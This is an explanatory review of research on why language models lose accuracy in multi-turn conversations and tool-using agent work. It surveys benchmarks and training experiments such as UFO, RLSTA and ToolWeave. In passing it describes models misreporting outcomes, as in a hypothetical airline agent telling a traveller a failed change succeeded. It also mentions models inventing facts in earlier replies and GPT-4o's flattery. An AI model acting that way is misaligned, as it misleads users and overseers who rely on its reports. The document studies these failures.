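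### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times in each form, which let them separate how well a model can do from how much its results vary. If $S$ is the set of ten scores for one instruction, they define

$$A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Here $A$ is aptitude, roughly the score in a model's best runs, and $U$ is unreliability, the gap between its best and worst scores. Spreading an instruction over several messages lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. A model's best and worst runs on the same instruction then differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly become less reliable rather than less capable.

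This conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. In four of the six tasks, an answer is either right or wrong. A model that solves such a problem in only two runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100. If its success rate falls from ten runs in ten to five, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The result does show that models could often still solve a task when the information arrived gradually. But their chance of solving it fell considerably, and someone who runs the model once depends on that chance.

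With a single message, setting the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero brought unreliability below 7 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In the longer conversations, unreliability stayed around 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some variation remains in practice at zero temperature, and one different word early on can change the course of a conversation.

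### Newer models

Newer models show a smaller drop. The February 2026 news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, from The Decoder, describes a rerun by Laban's team in which the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in September with 627 instructions and five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. These are points on a 100-point scale, so we can't compare them directly with the 33%, which is a percentage of the original score. GPT-4o allows a better comparison because it was in both studies. Its average fell by about 28 points in the 2025 results and by 19 in the replication, which used a temperature of zero, a limit of 1,000 tokens per reply and a slightly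 different set of coding problems. The change in test conditions therefore changed GPT-4o's loss by about 9 points, more than the 5.6-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna within the replication.

In the same replication, Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell the least when the instructions arrived in pieces, which tests of single exchanges alone would not have shown.

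Software around the model can also cause some of the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) examines models that answer questions with the help of a retriever, a program that searches for relevant documents. Scores fell over several messages both with and without the retriever. The retriever added another problem, because splitting a question changed which documents it found, even when the meaning stayed the same.

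### How much earlier replies contribute

Models in the 2025 study often answered before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on those early answers. A variant of the experiment in which the user repeated every shard in a final message supports this account. Over four tasks, the repetition raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the same list with no earlier conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier exchange must have lowered its score.

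In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this tendency to stick to an earlier line of reasoning "contextual inertia". In March 2026 they collected conversations that had ended in a wrong answer and had GPT-4o classify the cause as an earlier wrong reply, an earlier reply that was reasonable but became misleading once more information arrived, or a new mistake at the end. GPT-4o traced 70 to 90% of the failures to earlier replies.

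That share covers only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time with complete information, which excludes many failures caused by difficulty. It also rests on judgements made from reading transcripts, which can't establish what would have happened without the earlier replies. Building on an earlier reply is normal and often right, and the final answer resembled the reply before it about as closely in successful conversations as in failed ones.

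Li, Li and colleagues tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They replayed the user's messages from finished conversations, replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tool-calling tasks but fell by 13.3 on coding tasks, perhaps because an earlier program is a useful draft even when it needs changes. On tasks graded as right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

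The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them. But with about six attempts per conversation, some improvements would occur by chance, so on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the researchers compared each replacement with a rerun that kept the original reply. The replacements still scored 8.5 points higher on average than the reruns.

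So earlier replies cause some of the failures. Deleting all of them has a modest average effect, which is compatible with the high share of failures that GPT-4o attributed to them. Even if most failures start with an earlier reply, deletion may help little because it also removes useful work.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the drop comes from miscommunication between user and model about what the user means, not from a lack of ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer instructions given gradually as they would answer the same instructions in one message. The models reached 92 to 100% of their single-turn performance without a stronger model as a teacher. This fits Liu and Zhu's view, since the models evidently had most of the necessary ability already.

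### Scores on tool benchmarks

The tool-calling task in these studies uses single-turn requests from BFCL, so the model receives no tool results. BFCL also has multi-turn tasks, which are closer to an agent loop. The table shows scores from Hu, Wen and colleagues (*Trajectory2Gym*, October 2026). They took the figures for GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.0-Pro from another 2026 paper and tested the open Qwen3 models themselves. The single-turn columns are averages over several categories, including requests for which the model should not call a tool.

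| Model | Single-turn, synthetic requests | Single-turn, real users' requests | Multi-turn, basic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.8 | 77.1 | 60.0 |
| Gemini-3.0-Pro | 90.5 | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.5 | 67.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.5 | 73.4 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 91.5 | 76.3 | 65.0 |

The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scores 3 points below the largest on synthetic single-turn requests but 53 points below it on multi-turn tasks. The single-turn test barely distinguishes these models. Models stronger than GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.0-Pro have since appeared, so the table does not show the limit of what current models can do.

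Readers can also mistake BFCL's overall score for a measure of single tool calls. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, which tracks the leaderboard, version 4 weights agentic tasks, such as web search and memory, at 40% and multi-turn tasks at 30%. Single calls and requests that need no call make up the remaining 30%. Hu and colleagues use a different overall score, the average of the three columns in the table.

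Even a good multi-turn score on BFCL may not carry over to another multi-turn benchmark. Hu and colleagues compared their own 8-billion-parameter model with EnvFactory-8B, a public model that other researchers had trained for tool use:

| Test | EnvFactory-8B | Hu and colleagues' 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL overall | 77.55 | 78.62 |
| BFCL multi-turn, basic tasks | 68.00 | 68.00 |
| τ²-bench | 26.67 | 74.17 |

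The models almost tie on BFCL but are 47.5 points apart on τ²-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer. The researchers ran each task once, and their τ²-bench scores cover only 20 airline tasks, but chance cannot plausibly explain so large a gap. The models also had different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to one missing skill. Hu and colleagues built their data around chains of dependent steps, such as a failed lookup followed by a question to the customer and a second lookup, and τ²-bench tasks require similar chains.

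In one retail example, an agent called MUA-RL failed a task because it made correct calls in the wrong order. A customer wanted to change both the delivery address and the items in an order. The shop's system accepts a new address only while the order is pending, and changing the items ends that status. The agent had the right address but changed the items first, which blocked the address change. A grader that looked only at the item change would have found nothing wrong.

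After training on Hu and colleagues' data for long interactions, four of the five Qwen3 sizes lost between 6 and 13 points on the simplest requests from real users. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to gather information first, while the test required one immediate tool call.

### Errors that make further errors more likely

If each failure raises the chance of the next, accuracy should fall as a model's own mistakes accumulate in its context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from -99 to 99. Each message then names a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total.

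Nearly all the models got the first step right, but Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main experiment, completed fewer than half of its runs without a mistake once they reached 15 messages. The accuracy of individual additions also fell as the runs grew longer. An addition counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline was not simply one wrong total carrying forward.

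A longer context might lower accuracy even if it contains no mistakes. To separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues wrote the models' earlier answers themselves and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate at the hundredth message, while smaller models had become less accurate. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will add another error to a history full of them.

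Models that reason before answering did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed stable at the hundredth message even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the harness had removed the reasoning from previous messages. Deleting the history also reduced the effect in models without thinking.

In the results of Laban and colleagues, by contrast, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 36% and 39%, about as much as the other models. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Each message in the addition task contains everything the model needs for the next step, so it can work out the step afresh. When instructions are split across messages, a reasoning model can still guess at a missing requirement and later treat its guess as something the user said. The reasoning models also wrote replies about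 a third longer than the other models did, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

Adding numbers from a list is far simpler than an agent's work, which can often be done correctly in several ways. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks, including a simulated web shop. In some of these settings, an agent can undo its mistakes, but the researchers' main measure of success gives no credit for doing so.

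*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, analysed around 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four benchmarks, including BFCL and τ²-bench. It sorts the failures into three groups: faults in planning and acting, in monitoring progress, and in evaluating the outcome. For the airline's agent, these could mean booking the wrong flight, overlooking the error about the 07:10, and telling the traveller that the change had succeeded when it had not. The researchers found some of the same patterns across benchmarks and model families, and they call for training that gives feedback on individual steps.

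### How much the test itself contributes

The same model can get noticeably different scores on the same multi-turn tasks from one run to the next. Liu and colleagues ran BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, with five models and ten random seeds, which fix a program's random choices. Single-turn scores barely changed, but multi-turn scores varied by up to about 3%, because a small early difference can lead to different tool calls and then to different results.

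The format of the history mattered more. Some researchers pass earlier messages and tool results to the model as separate messages, with the markers used in its training, while others paste the whole history into one user message. Separate messages raised multi-turn scores by about 6 to 8% over a single message with the same content. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history added another 2 to 5% for reasoning models.

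Liu and colleagues then added a few instructions about multi-turn work to BFCL's standard system prompt. For Qwen3-4B, this helped at least as much as RL training typically does. A research team that trains a model and also improves its prompt could easily credit the training with a gain that came from the prompt.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, found a much larger effect of reasoning for its M2 model, which reasons between tool calls. With the same weights, M2 scored 87 on τ²-bench when the harness kept this reasoning in the history and 64 when it didn't. Products can also lose reasoning this way, as when a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased the model's earlier reasoning.

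Old reasoning is not always useful, though. The Qwen3 models did well without it in the addition task, perhaps because each step needed only the last total and one new number. An agent serving a customer, however, may need its reasons for ruling out an option ten steps earlier.

The effects of seed and format are too small to explain the widest gaps. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B scored 22.7 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, compared with 88.5 and 79.3 on the two single-turn groups. But a different format could easily reverse a smaller gap, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B's 5-point lead over GPT-5.5 on multi-turn tasks, especially when the scores come from different laboratories.

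### Why a gap does not identify its cause

A lower multi-turn score is often taken as a sign that a model had too little multi-turn training. Length alone can produce the same result. If errors are independent and the model never repairs one, Sinha and colleagues show, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ can complete this many steps with probability $s$:

$$H_s\approx\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

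With $p=0.99$, the model scores 99% on one-step tasks but completes only about half of 69-step tasks. If $p$ rises to 0.999, the length it can complete half the time increases to about 693 steps. Two models less than one point apart in a single exchange can therefore differ tenfold in the length of task they complete half the time. Both assumptions are simplifications, but the example shows that a model can score much lower on multi-step tasks than on one-step tasks without having a specific weakness in multi-turn work.

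Later questions or tasks in an interaction can also be harder in themselves. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, but the follow-up is a different question and may well be more difficult. BFCL's comparison has the same limitation, because its multi-turn tasks aren't longer versions of its single-turn ones.

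Laban and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same task throughout, but they change when the model receives the information. Their scores can't be used to tell why a model answers too early. It may have learned the habit from single exchanges, where prompts are usually complete, or from human raters who preferred a quick answer over a clarifying question. It may also be poor at recognising missing information.

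The success of *Found in Conversation* doesn't show that one-shot training caused the weakness either, since training can correct a weakness whatever caused it. To find out, researchers would have to train identical models on different kinds of data and test them on the same tasks. Liu and colleagues did this on a small scale, and the multi-turn data made the multi-turn score worse.

Models now succeed at some tasks much larger than those in these benchmarks. Jarred Sumner reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that Claude had helped move Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig. At one mistake per thousand lines, the new version would have started with more than 500. A project this large can't depend on getting every step right, so the agents or the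 engineer must have found and fixed errors along the way.

Porting a program suits an agent unusually well. The old code defines what the new code should do, so the agent has the main requirements from the start, and a compiler rejects many kinds of mistake. Models talking to the simulated users of Laban and colleagues had neither advantage. A model could therefore do well on a port of half a million lines and still go wrong in a short conversation with a user who mentions an important requirement in the third message.

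## Experiments that compare one-shot with multi-turn training

Since 2025, several teams have trained copies of the same model in different ways and compared them on the same tests, with conflicting results. Single-turn training made some models repeat their mistakes, and training over several attempts reduced the problem. But in the most direct comparison for tool calls, both single-turn and multi-turn data lowered a model's multi-turn score, and multi-turn data lowered it more.

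### Learning to try again

Liu, Wang and colleagues predicted from entropy that single-turn RL leads to repetition, and tested this on maths problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with single-turn RL, then gave it up to five attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, they told it only to try again. In about 70% of the cases where all five attempts failed, the model gave exactly the same answer every time.

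They also compared public models before and after RL, measuring the share of each model's answers that didn't repeat an earlier one. This share fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a model with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0% to 15.4% for one with 1.5 billion. It fell for all the other models too, sometimes only a little, such as from 57.6% to 51.7% for a model with 7 billion. The developers of these models used different RL methods, so the figures don't show whether a model's size affects the drop. A higher share isn't necessarily better, since a model that guessed at random would also rarely repeat an answer.

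The remedy, Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO), turns an ordinary set of maths problems into multi-turn training. After a wrong answer, the training program adds that answer and the words "Try Again" to the context, and the model answers again until it is right or runs out of attempts. The reward for the whole sequence is

$$R=c\,\gamma^{T}-\lambda\Big(1-\frac{E}{T}\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of attempts, $E$ is the number of different answers among them, and $c$ is 1 if the last answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives earlier success a larger reward, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for repetition. With $\gamma=0.5$, a correct first answer receives 0.5 and a correct second answer receives 0.25. Five different wrong answers receive 0, but the same wrong answer given five times receives $-0.8\lambda$. The reward therefore favors new answers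 even on problems the model never solves. Malformed answers receive a small extra penalty.

UFO raised success within five attempts by up to 14% over single-turn RL. But the single-turn model made its five attempts independently, without being told when an answer was wrong, so the 14% reflects both the training and the feedback during the test. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested models trained with one, five or ten attempts under the same five-attempt conditions. Those trained with five or ten did a little over 6% better, in relative terms, than the one trained with a single attempt, which is the better estimate of the effect of training alone.

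Some of the gain may come from learning to rule out answers. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 75.2% of questions correctly within five attempts before RL, 66.8% after single-turn RL on maths and 85.2% after UFO. But MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeated an answer would always find the right one within four attempts, even by guessing.

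Not repeating a failed action is still useful for the airline's agent. But the agent gets an error message that explains what went wrong, while the models solving maths problems were told only "Try Again". A bad call can also change the booking, whereas a wrong maths answer does no damage. The experiment shows that single-turn RL can make small models worse at revising an answer, but it did not include any tools.

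### Seven hundred examples of each kind

Liu, Qian and colleagues compared single-turn with multi-turn training on tool calls. They built a training set of each kind, with about 700 examples apiece, from xLAM and ToolACE, two public collections of tool-calling examples. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set with RL, using identical settings and 20 passes through the data, and tested both copies on BFCL.

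| Training | Multi-turn | Single-turn, synthetic | Single-turn, real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 88.5 | 79.3 |
| Single-turn data | 20.2 | 89.5 | 79.9 |
| Multi-turn data | 15.9 | 88.6 | 80.7 |

The researchers suspect that the multi-turn examples were too noisy. A recorded conversation can contain a poor early decision that the dataset labels as correct and that later steps build on. For example, if a recorded airline agent first searched for flights on the wrong day, training would reward the model for making the same mistake.

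The experiment used only one model and trained each copy once. Repeated tests of the trained copies gave similar scores, but they are little evidence of how much the results would differ after a second training run. The 2.5-point loss after single-turn training could easily be due to chance. The 6.8-point loss after multi-turn training is harder to attribute to chance, though it also needs to be replicated.

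The two sets also differed in how they were filtered. The researchers removed single-turn examples that the model already solved in all eight trial attempts, but used the multi-turn examples as published. Their RL method, GRPO, generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If every response is right, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The multi-turn set may therefore have contained fewer useful examples, which could explain a smaller gain but not a loss.

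More importantly, this RL optimised one response at a time, always as the continuation of a recorded conversation. The model received a reward only if its next tool calls exactly matched the recorded ones, so even sensible alternatives earned nothing. It also never had to respond to the results of its own calls. The experiment therefore tests multi-turn data but doesn't show what RL on whole trajectories would have done.

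Better multi-turn data did not have the same harmful effect. Liu, Qian and colleagues later took conversations from another source and discarded prompts on which a stronger model failed all eight attempts, which probably removed many with wrong labels. After training on about 2,600 of the remaining examples, Qwen3-4B scored 39.4 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Most of the improvement came from a better system prompt, which alone had already raised the score from 22.7 to 37.2. On ACEBench, another tool-calling benchmark, a version trained on 6,000 examples improved from 65.4 to 77.5 with the benchmark's standard prompt.

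### Synthetic conversations that help

In *FunReason-MT Technical Report*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2025) got a much larger improvement from multi-turn data. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the same 4-billion-parameter model. SFT on synthetic conversations raised its multi-turn BFCL score from 15.75 to 46.90, and RL then raised it to 57.75. Its average single-turn score also rose, from 78.2 to 85.5.

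Their generator works backwards from tool calls to requests. It starts with a map of which tools depend on which others, picks a target tool and makes the calls needed to reach it. In one example, the program looks up the postcodes of two cities and uses them to buy tickets between the cities. A language model then writes a request that mentions only the cities and the tickets, so a model answering it has to work out that it needs the postcodes. Another model tries to produce the calls, and a critic gives it hints after each failure. The generator keeps the example only if the calls eventually match the known solution.

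Even this data, which comes from a generator built for multi-turn tool use, contains a mistake that a model has no chance to notice in a single exchange. In the published version of the ticket example, the model requests both postcodes and buys the tickets in the same output, using the invented postcodes 12345 and 67890 instead of waiting for the lookups to return.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of having several turns, because Xu and colleagues combined 17,000 multi-turn samples with examples from another tool-calling dataset and did not train a comparison model on an equal amount of single-turn data from the same generator. They also split the conversations at each reply and trained the model on one reply at a time. A large gain therefore did not require training on whole runs, at least during supervised fine-tuning.

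The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. On BFCL's newer web-search and memory tasks, which are unlike the training data, the overall score rose from 8.9 to 15.1. The web-search score rose from 5 to 16, but the memory score rose only from 12.7 to 14.2. The memory score is an average that combines large changes in opposite directions. It rose from 14.8 to 36.8 when the agent stored its memory as a running summary, but fell from 11.6 to zero when the agent searched its memory by similarity of meaning.

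### Synthetic conversations that harm

Other synthetic conversations made models worse. In *ToolWeave*, Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues (2026) compared their own generator with two earlier ones, ToolDial and ToolFlow. They fine-tuned three models on about 3,200 conversations from each generator and measured the models' multi-turn BFCL scores.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Phi-4 |
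|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.25 | 12.50 | 3.12 |
| ToolDial | 1.75 | 3.75 | 2.00 |
| ToolFlow | 7.50 | 23.50 | 10.12 |
| ToolWeave | 21.12 | 39.75 | 29.50 |

All three models did worse after training on ToolDial than before. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute this to its narrow range, since every conversation follows one of 21 fixed patterns and includes at most two tool calls. In BFCL, by contrast, 648 of the 800 multi-turn conversations contain at least one request that needs several calls. ToolWeave plans the tools and the source of each piece of information before it writes any dialogue. In about 41% of its turns, a later call uses the result of an earlier one. The researchers found no such turns in the ToolDial or ToolFlow conversations.

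Invented information is another possible cause, but it doesn't fully explain the scores. In samples of 200 conversations from each source, 80% of ToolWeave's were free of made-up tool names, values and statements, compared with 46.5% of ToolDial's and 16.5% of ToolFlow's. Yet ToolFlow's conversations produced better models than ToolDial's. The type of error may matter more than the total. Invented tool names appeared in 30.5% of the ToolDial conversations and 5% of ToolFlow's, and a model that learns to call tools that don't exist will fail even if it plans well.

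Khandelwal and colleagues had to recreate ToolFlow from its published prompts, and the conversations came from different language models, so the comparison between generators is not entirely fair. Their test of ToolWeave's parts avoids these problems. They removed one part of the generator at a time, used the same language model to write all the conversations, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the results. The model trained on data from the full generator scored 19.88. Without the generator's final stage, which varies the wording and adds failed calls and recoveries, the score was 13.62. With random sequences of tools it was 12.25, and with only a rough plan of each conversation it was 7.50, below the untrained model's 9.25. All four versions produced multi-turn conversations, so having several turns wasn't enough to make the training useful.

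Data without multi-turn conversations can also improve multi-turn scores. *TIER* (2026) compares models trained the same way on three collections, in which every example has one user message. The examples could still require several dependent tool calls, so this was not one-shot training. The model trained on DepthBench, the smallest collection, scored 39.1 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, while the other two scored 24.1 and 21.2. The three models' single-turn scores differed by only a few points.

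The two weaker collections were xLAM and ToolACE, the sources Liu, Qian and colleagues used for their matched comparison. In xLAM, the recorded calls often did not match the tool descriptions, for example by giving an argument the wrong name or type. ToolACE contained about 26,000 tools but only about 10,000 examples, so the model saw most tools at most once. These faults make it more plausible that poor data caused the drop to 15.9, although the two experiments did not use exactly the same examples.

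### One-shot answers as a guide for later replies

If a model can solve a problem in one exchange but fails when the details arrive gradually, its one-shot ability can help with training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that giving instructions gradually lowered accuracy by more than 20% on average when a model had one attempt. When it had eight attempts and only one had to be right, the drop was less than 7%. This fits Laban and colleagues' finding that models lose more reliability than ability.

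Their method, reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors (RLSTA), takes school maths problems and splits each into several messages. It keeps only the conversations after which the model does worse than it would with the complete problem in one message. The model then generates a group of $G$ candidates for the final reply, and each candidate receives the reward

$$R=R_v+\frac{1}{G}R_s,\qquad R_s=\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{n}p_k\Big)^{1/n}$$

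$R_v$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. To calculate $R_s$, the training program gives the original model the complete problem in one message and finds the probability that the model would assign to each token of the reply, given the tokens before it. $R_s$ is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so it is high when the reply resembles what the original model would have written without the misleading conversation.

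For a three-token reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, $R_s$ is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. The experiments use a group size $G$ of eight, so $R_s/G$ adds about 0.09 to the reward. Dividing by $G$ keeps the addition small enough that a correct candidate never scores below the group's average when at least one candidate is wrong.

RLSTA raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 from 77.2% to 90.3% on maths problems revealed gradually, while RL with the correctness reward alone reached 83.9%. RLSTA also raised accuracy on code from 37.0% to 55.2%, although the training contained only maths. Single-turn accuracy on maths barely changed. A version that used only $R_s$ worked about as well as the full method, so it could be useful for tasks whose answers are hard to check.

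In one example, about the cost of a course of physical therapy, an earlier reply had invented an insurance policy that covered 80% of the bill. Before RLSTA training, the model kept the invented policy when the user supplied the hourly rate, and answered $600. After RLSTA, it used only the user's messages and gave the correct answer, $3,000.

SFT was less reliable. Training models to give a correct one-shot answer at the end of a multi-turn conversation improved their accuracy on maths problems that were revealed gradually. But it lowered the accuracy of three of the four models in conversations where the user first gave wrong numbers and then corrected them.

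The conversations in these experiments contained no tool calls, and the user eventually supplied every necessary fact. No opening prompt could include every fact the airline's agent needs, because the agent finds out that the 07:10 is full only by trying to book it. A version of RLSTA for agents would have to collect such results into one prompt before calculating $R_s$. It would also need a model that can solve the task from that prompt, since the method relies on an ability the model already has.

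### RL on whole runs can collapse

RL on complete tool-using runs comes closest to an agent's real work, but it can leave a model unable to call tools. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two very small models on 300 BFCL tasks and tested them on others. During SFT, they split the conversations into separate steps and trained the models on each step. During RL, a model earned a positive reward only if it completed an entire conversation.

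| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| RL on whole runs | 0 | 1.5 |
| SFT on separate steps | 16.75 | 20 |
| SFT, then RL | 17.25 | 0 |
| RL alternating with SFT on failed tasks | 20.0 | 23.25 |

Supervised fine-tuning on separate steps raised both models' average scores across four kinds of multi-turn task, while reinforcement learning on whole runs drastically lowered them. This result doesn't support one-shot training, because the separate steps came from multi-turn conversations and included later stages of a task.

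The collapse began with the special tokens that mark where a tool call starts and where a message ends. RL made some of these far too likely. At first, stray markers appeared in ordinary replies. Later, the model output little more than a marker opening a tool call and another ending the message, with no call in between. An agent in this condition stops without doing anything, even if it could otherwise have selected the right tool.

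Hao and colleagues argue that the underlying ability survived. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on ACEBench with two formats for tool calls, the benchmark's own and the one used in training. After RL on whole runs, the model scored zero in the training format but 24.75 in the benchmark's format, close to its original 26. After SFT, it scored 24.1 in the training format and zero in the benchmark's, so it had evidently learned to call tools in one particular way.

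However, most of the surviving ability was in simple calls. On ACEBench's multi-turn tasks, the model scored zero in the unfamiliar format both before and after RL, so the test doesn't show that the ability to complete long tasks survived. It does show that changing the format can hide or reveal a skill.

The most effective treatments alternated RL with SFT. After a round of RL, the researchers collected the tasks that the model had failed on every attempt and trained it on correct solutions. Adding written comments on the strengths and mistakes of the model's attempts raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score further, to 25.75, but lowered Qwen3-1.7B's from 23.25 to 19.5. Both treatments made Qwen2.5-1.5B much worse in ACEBench's unfamiliar format, where it scored 8.75 without the comments and 12 with them.

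### Why the results differ

The quality of the data explains more of the disagreement than the number of turns does. The best evidence is the test of ToolWeave's parts, where changes to the generator moved the same model from well above its starting score to below it. Data quality also helps explain why Liu, Qian and colleagues saw a loss from multi-turn data while Xu and colleagues saw a gain of 31 points after SFT with models of the same size. But Xu and colleagues also used more than twenty times as many multi-turn examples and a different training method, so we can't attribute the whole difference to quality.

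Results also depend on how closely the training data matches the test. Training on ToolDial lowered every model's BFCL score but raised Phi-4's score from 34.1 to 55.6 on the first level of API-Bank, another tool-calling benchmark. The large gains in *FunReason-MT Technical Report* shrank on unfamiliar tasks. In the matched comparison, however, a mismatch with BFCL can't explain why the multi-turn data did worse than the single-turn data. Liu, Qian and colleagues compared numerical representations of the texts and found that the two sets were almost equally similar to BFCL's multi-turn tasks, with scores of 0.063 for the multi-turn set and 0.065 for the single-turn set.

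Model size matters less. Training on ToolDial harmed Llama models with both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and training with UFO helped models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Very small models may be especially prone to collapse during RL, since they rarely complete a whole task and so receive few positive rewards. None of these experiments trained a leading commercial model, and a model that already completes most of its tasks would have far more successes to learn from.

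Feedback during training seems to matter most for learning to revise. In UFO, the model is told that its answer was wrong and has to continue from there. In otherwise similar five-attempt training, peak performance was more than 8% higher with the "Try Again" message than with a blank in its place. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) includes a training task with more informative feedback, in which a model submits a program, reads the test results and corrects the code. Some gains are possible without feedback, since SFT on recorded conversations greatly improved the model of Xu and colleagues. Feedback alone also isn't enough, since the models trained by Hao and colleagues collapsed despite having it.

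Some gains may also be due to a poor starting prompt. Xu and colleagues did not report their model's score with better instructions before training, so part of its improvement could come from habits that a few sentences in the system prompt would also have produced.

A cleaner experiment would train three copies of one model on the same tasks: one on opening steps alone, one on every step of recorded runs, and one on runs it carries out itself. It would keep the amount of training equal, repeat each training run several times, and test the models with unfamiliar tools. None of these studies does all of this.

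Developers can also mix the formats. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of training tasks that all require several tool calls. Of these tasks, 41% contain one user message and the rest contain several. The tasks with several messages averaged around 13 turns and 30 tool calls. During RL, the developers randomly presented the tools through one of two interfaces, which should make it harder for a model to learn only one way of calling them.

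## Experiments that measure what training was not aimed at

Most training experiments report only the scores that the researchers hoped to raise. A few also test skills that the training did not target, and some of those experiments have found severe losses. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model for writing mathematical proofs, almost entirely lost the ability to call tools, but about a hundred examples restored most of it.

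### How an unmeasured behaviour can worsen

A behavioural axis is one aspect of behaviour that researchers can measure separately, such as flattery, calling tools correctly or stopping on time. During training, the loss or reward determines how the model's weights change, and test scores then determine which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) the developers keep. The same weights produce all of the model's behaviour, so training aimed at one axis usually changes others too. If an axis affects neither the training signal nor the choice of checkpoint, nothing corrects a change in it.

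Suppose an airline fine-tunes its agent to answer questions about baggage rules and tests it only on those questions.

| Version | Baggage questions answered correctly (measured) | Rebookings completed (not measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 80% |
| Checkpoint A | 90% | 78% |
| Checkpoint B | 90% | 35% |

The checkpoints tie on the only score the airline has, so it has no basis for choosing between them. If B had answered 91% correctly, the airline would have chosen B every time. Adding more baggage questions wouldn't help, because they would only measure the same ability more precisely.

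Undirected changes are more likely to damage an unmeasured skill such as tool use than to improve it, though they could do either, because developers have usually already trained the starting model to use tools. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific cause of the damage. The text used for SFT comes from another source, and some of its tokens contradict the model's confident predictions. For example, the model may expect "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron". To fit the text, training has to weaken a strong preference that the model may rely on elsewhere.

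They tested this by giving such tokens less weight in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t \tilde H_t\,\log P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the training text's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The weight $\tilde H_t$ is the entropy of the model's 20 most likely next tokens, scaled between 0 and 1, so it is close to zero when the model is confident. Ordinary SFT on 19,000 maths solutions raised Qwen3-4B's maths average from 68.3 to 69.4 but lowered its average on three general tests from 81.1 to 76.5. With the new weighting, the maths average was 69.3 and the general average 80.1. GLM4-9B still lost 3.9 points on the general tests with the new weighting, compared with 6.0 under ordinary SFT, so training on tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions explains only part of the loss.

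The flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o is a well-known example from a product, but experiments make it easier to trace what changed and why.

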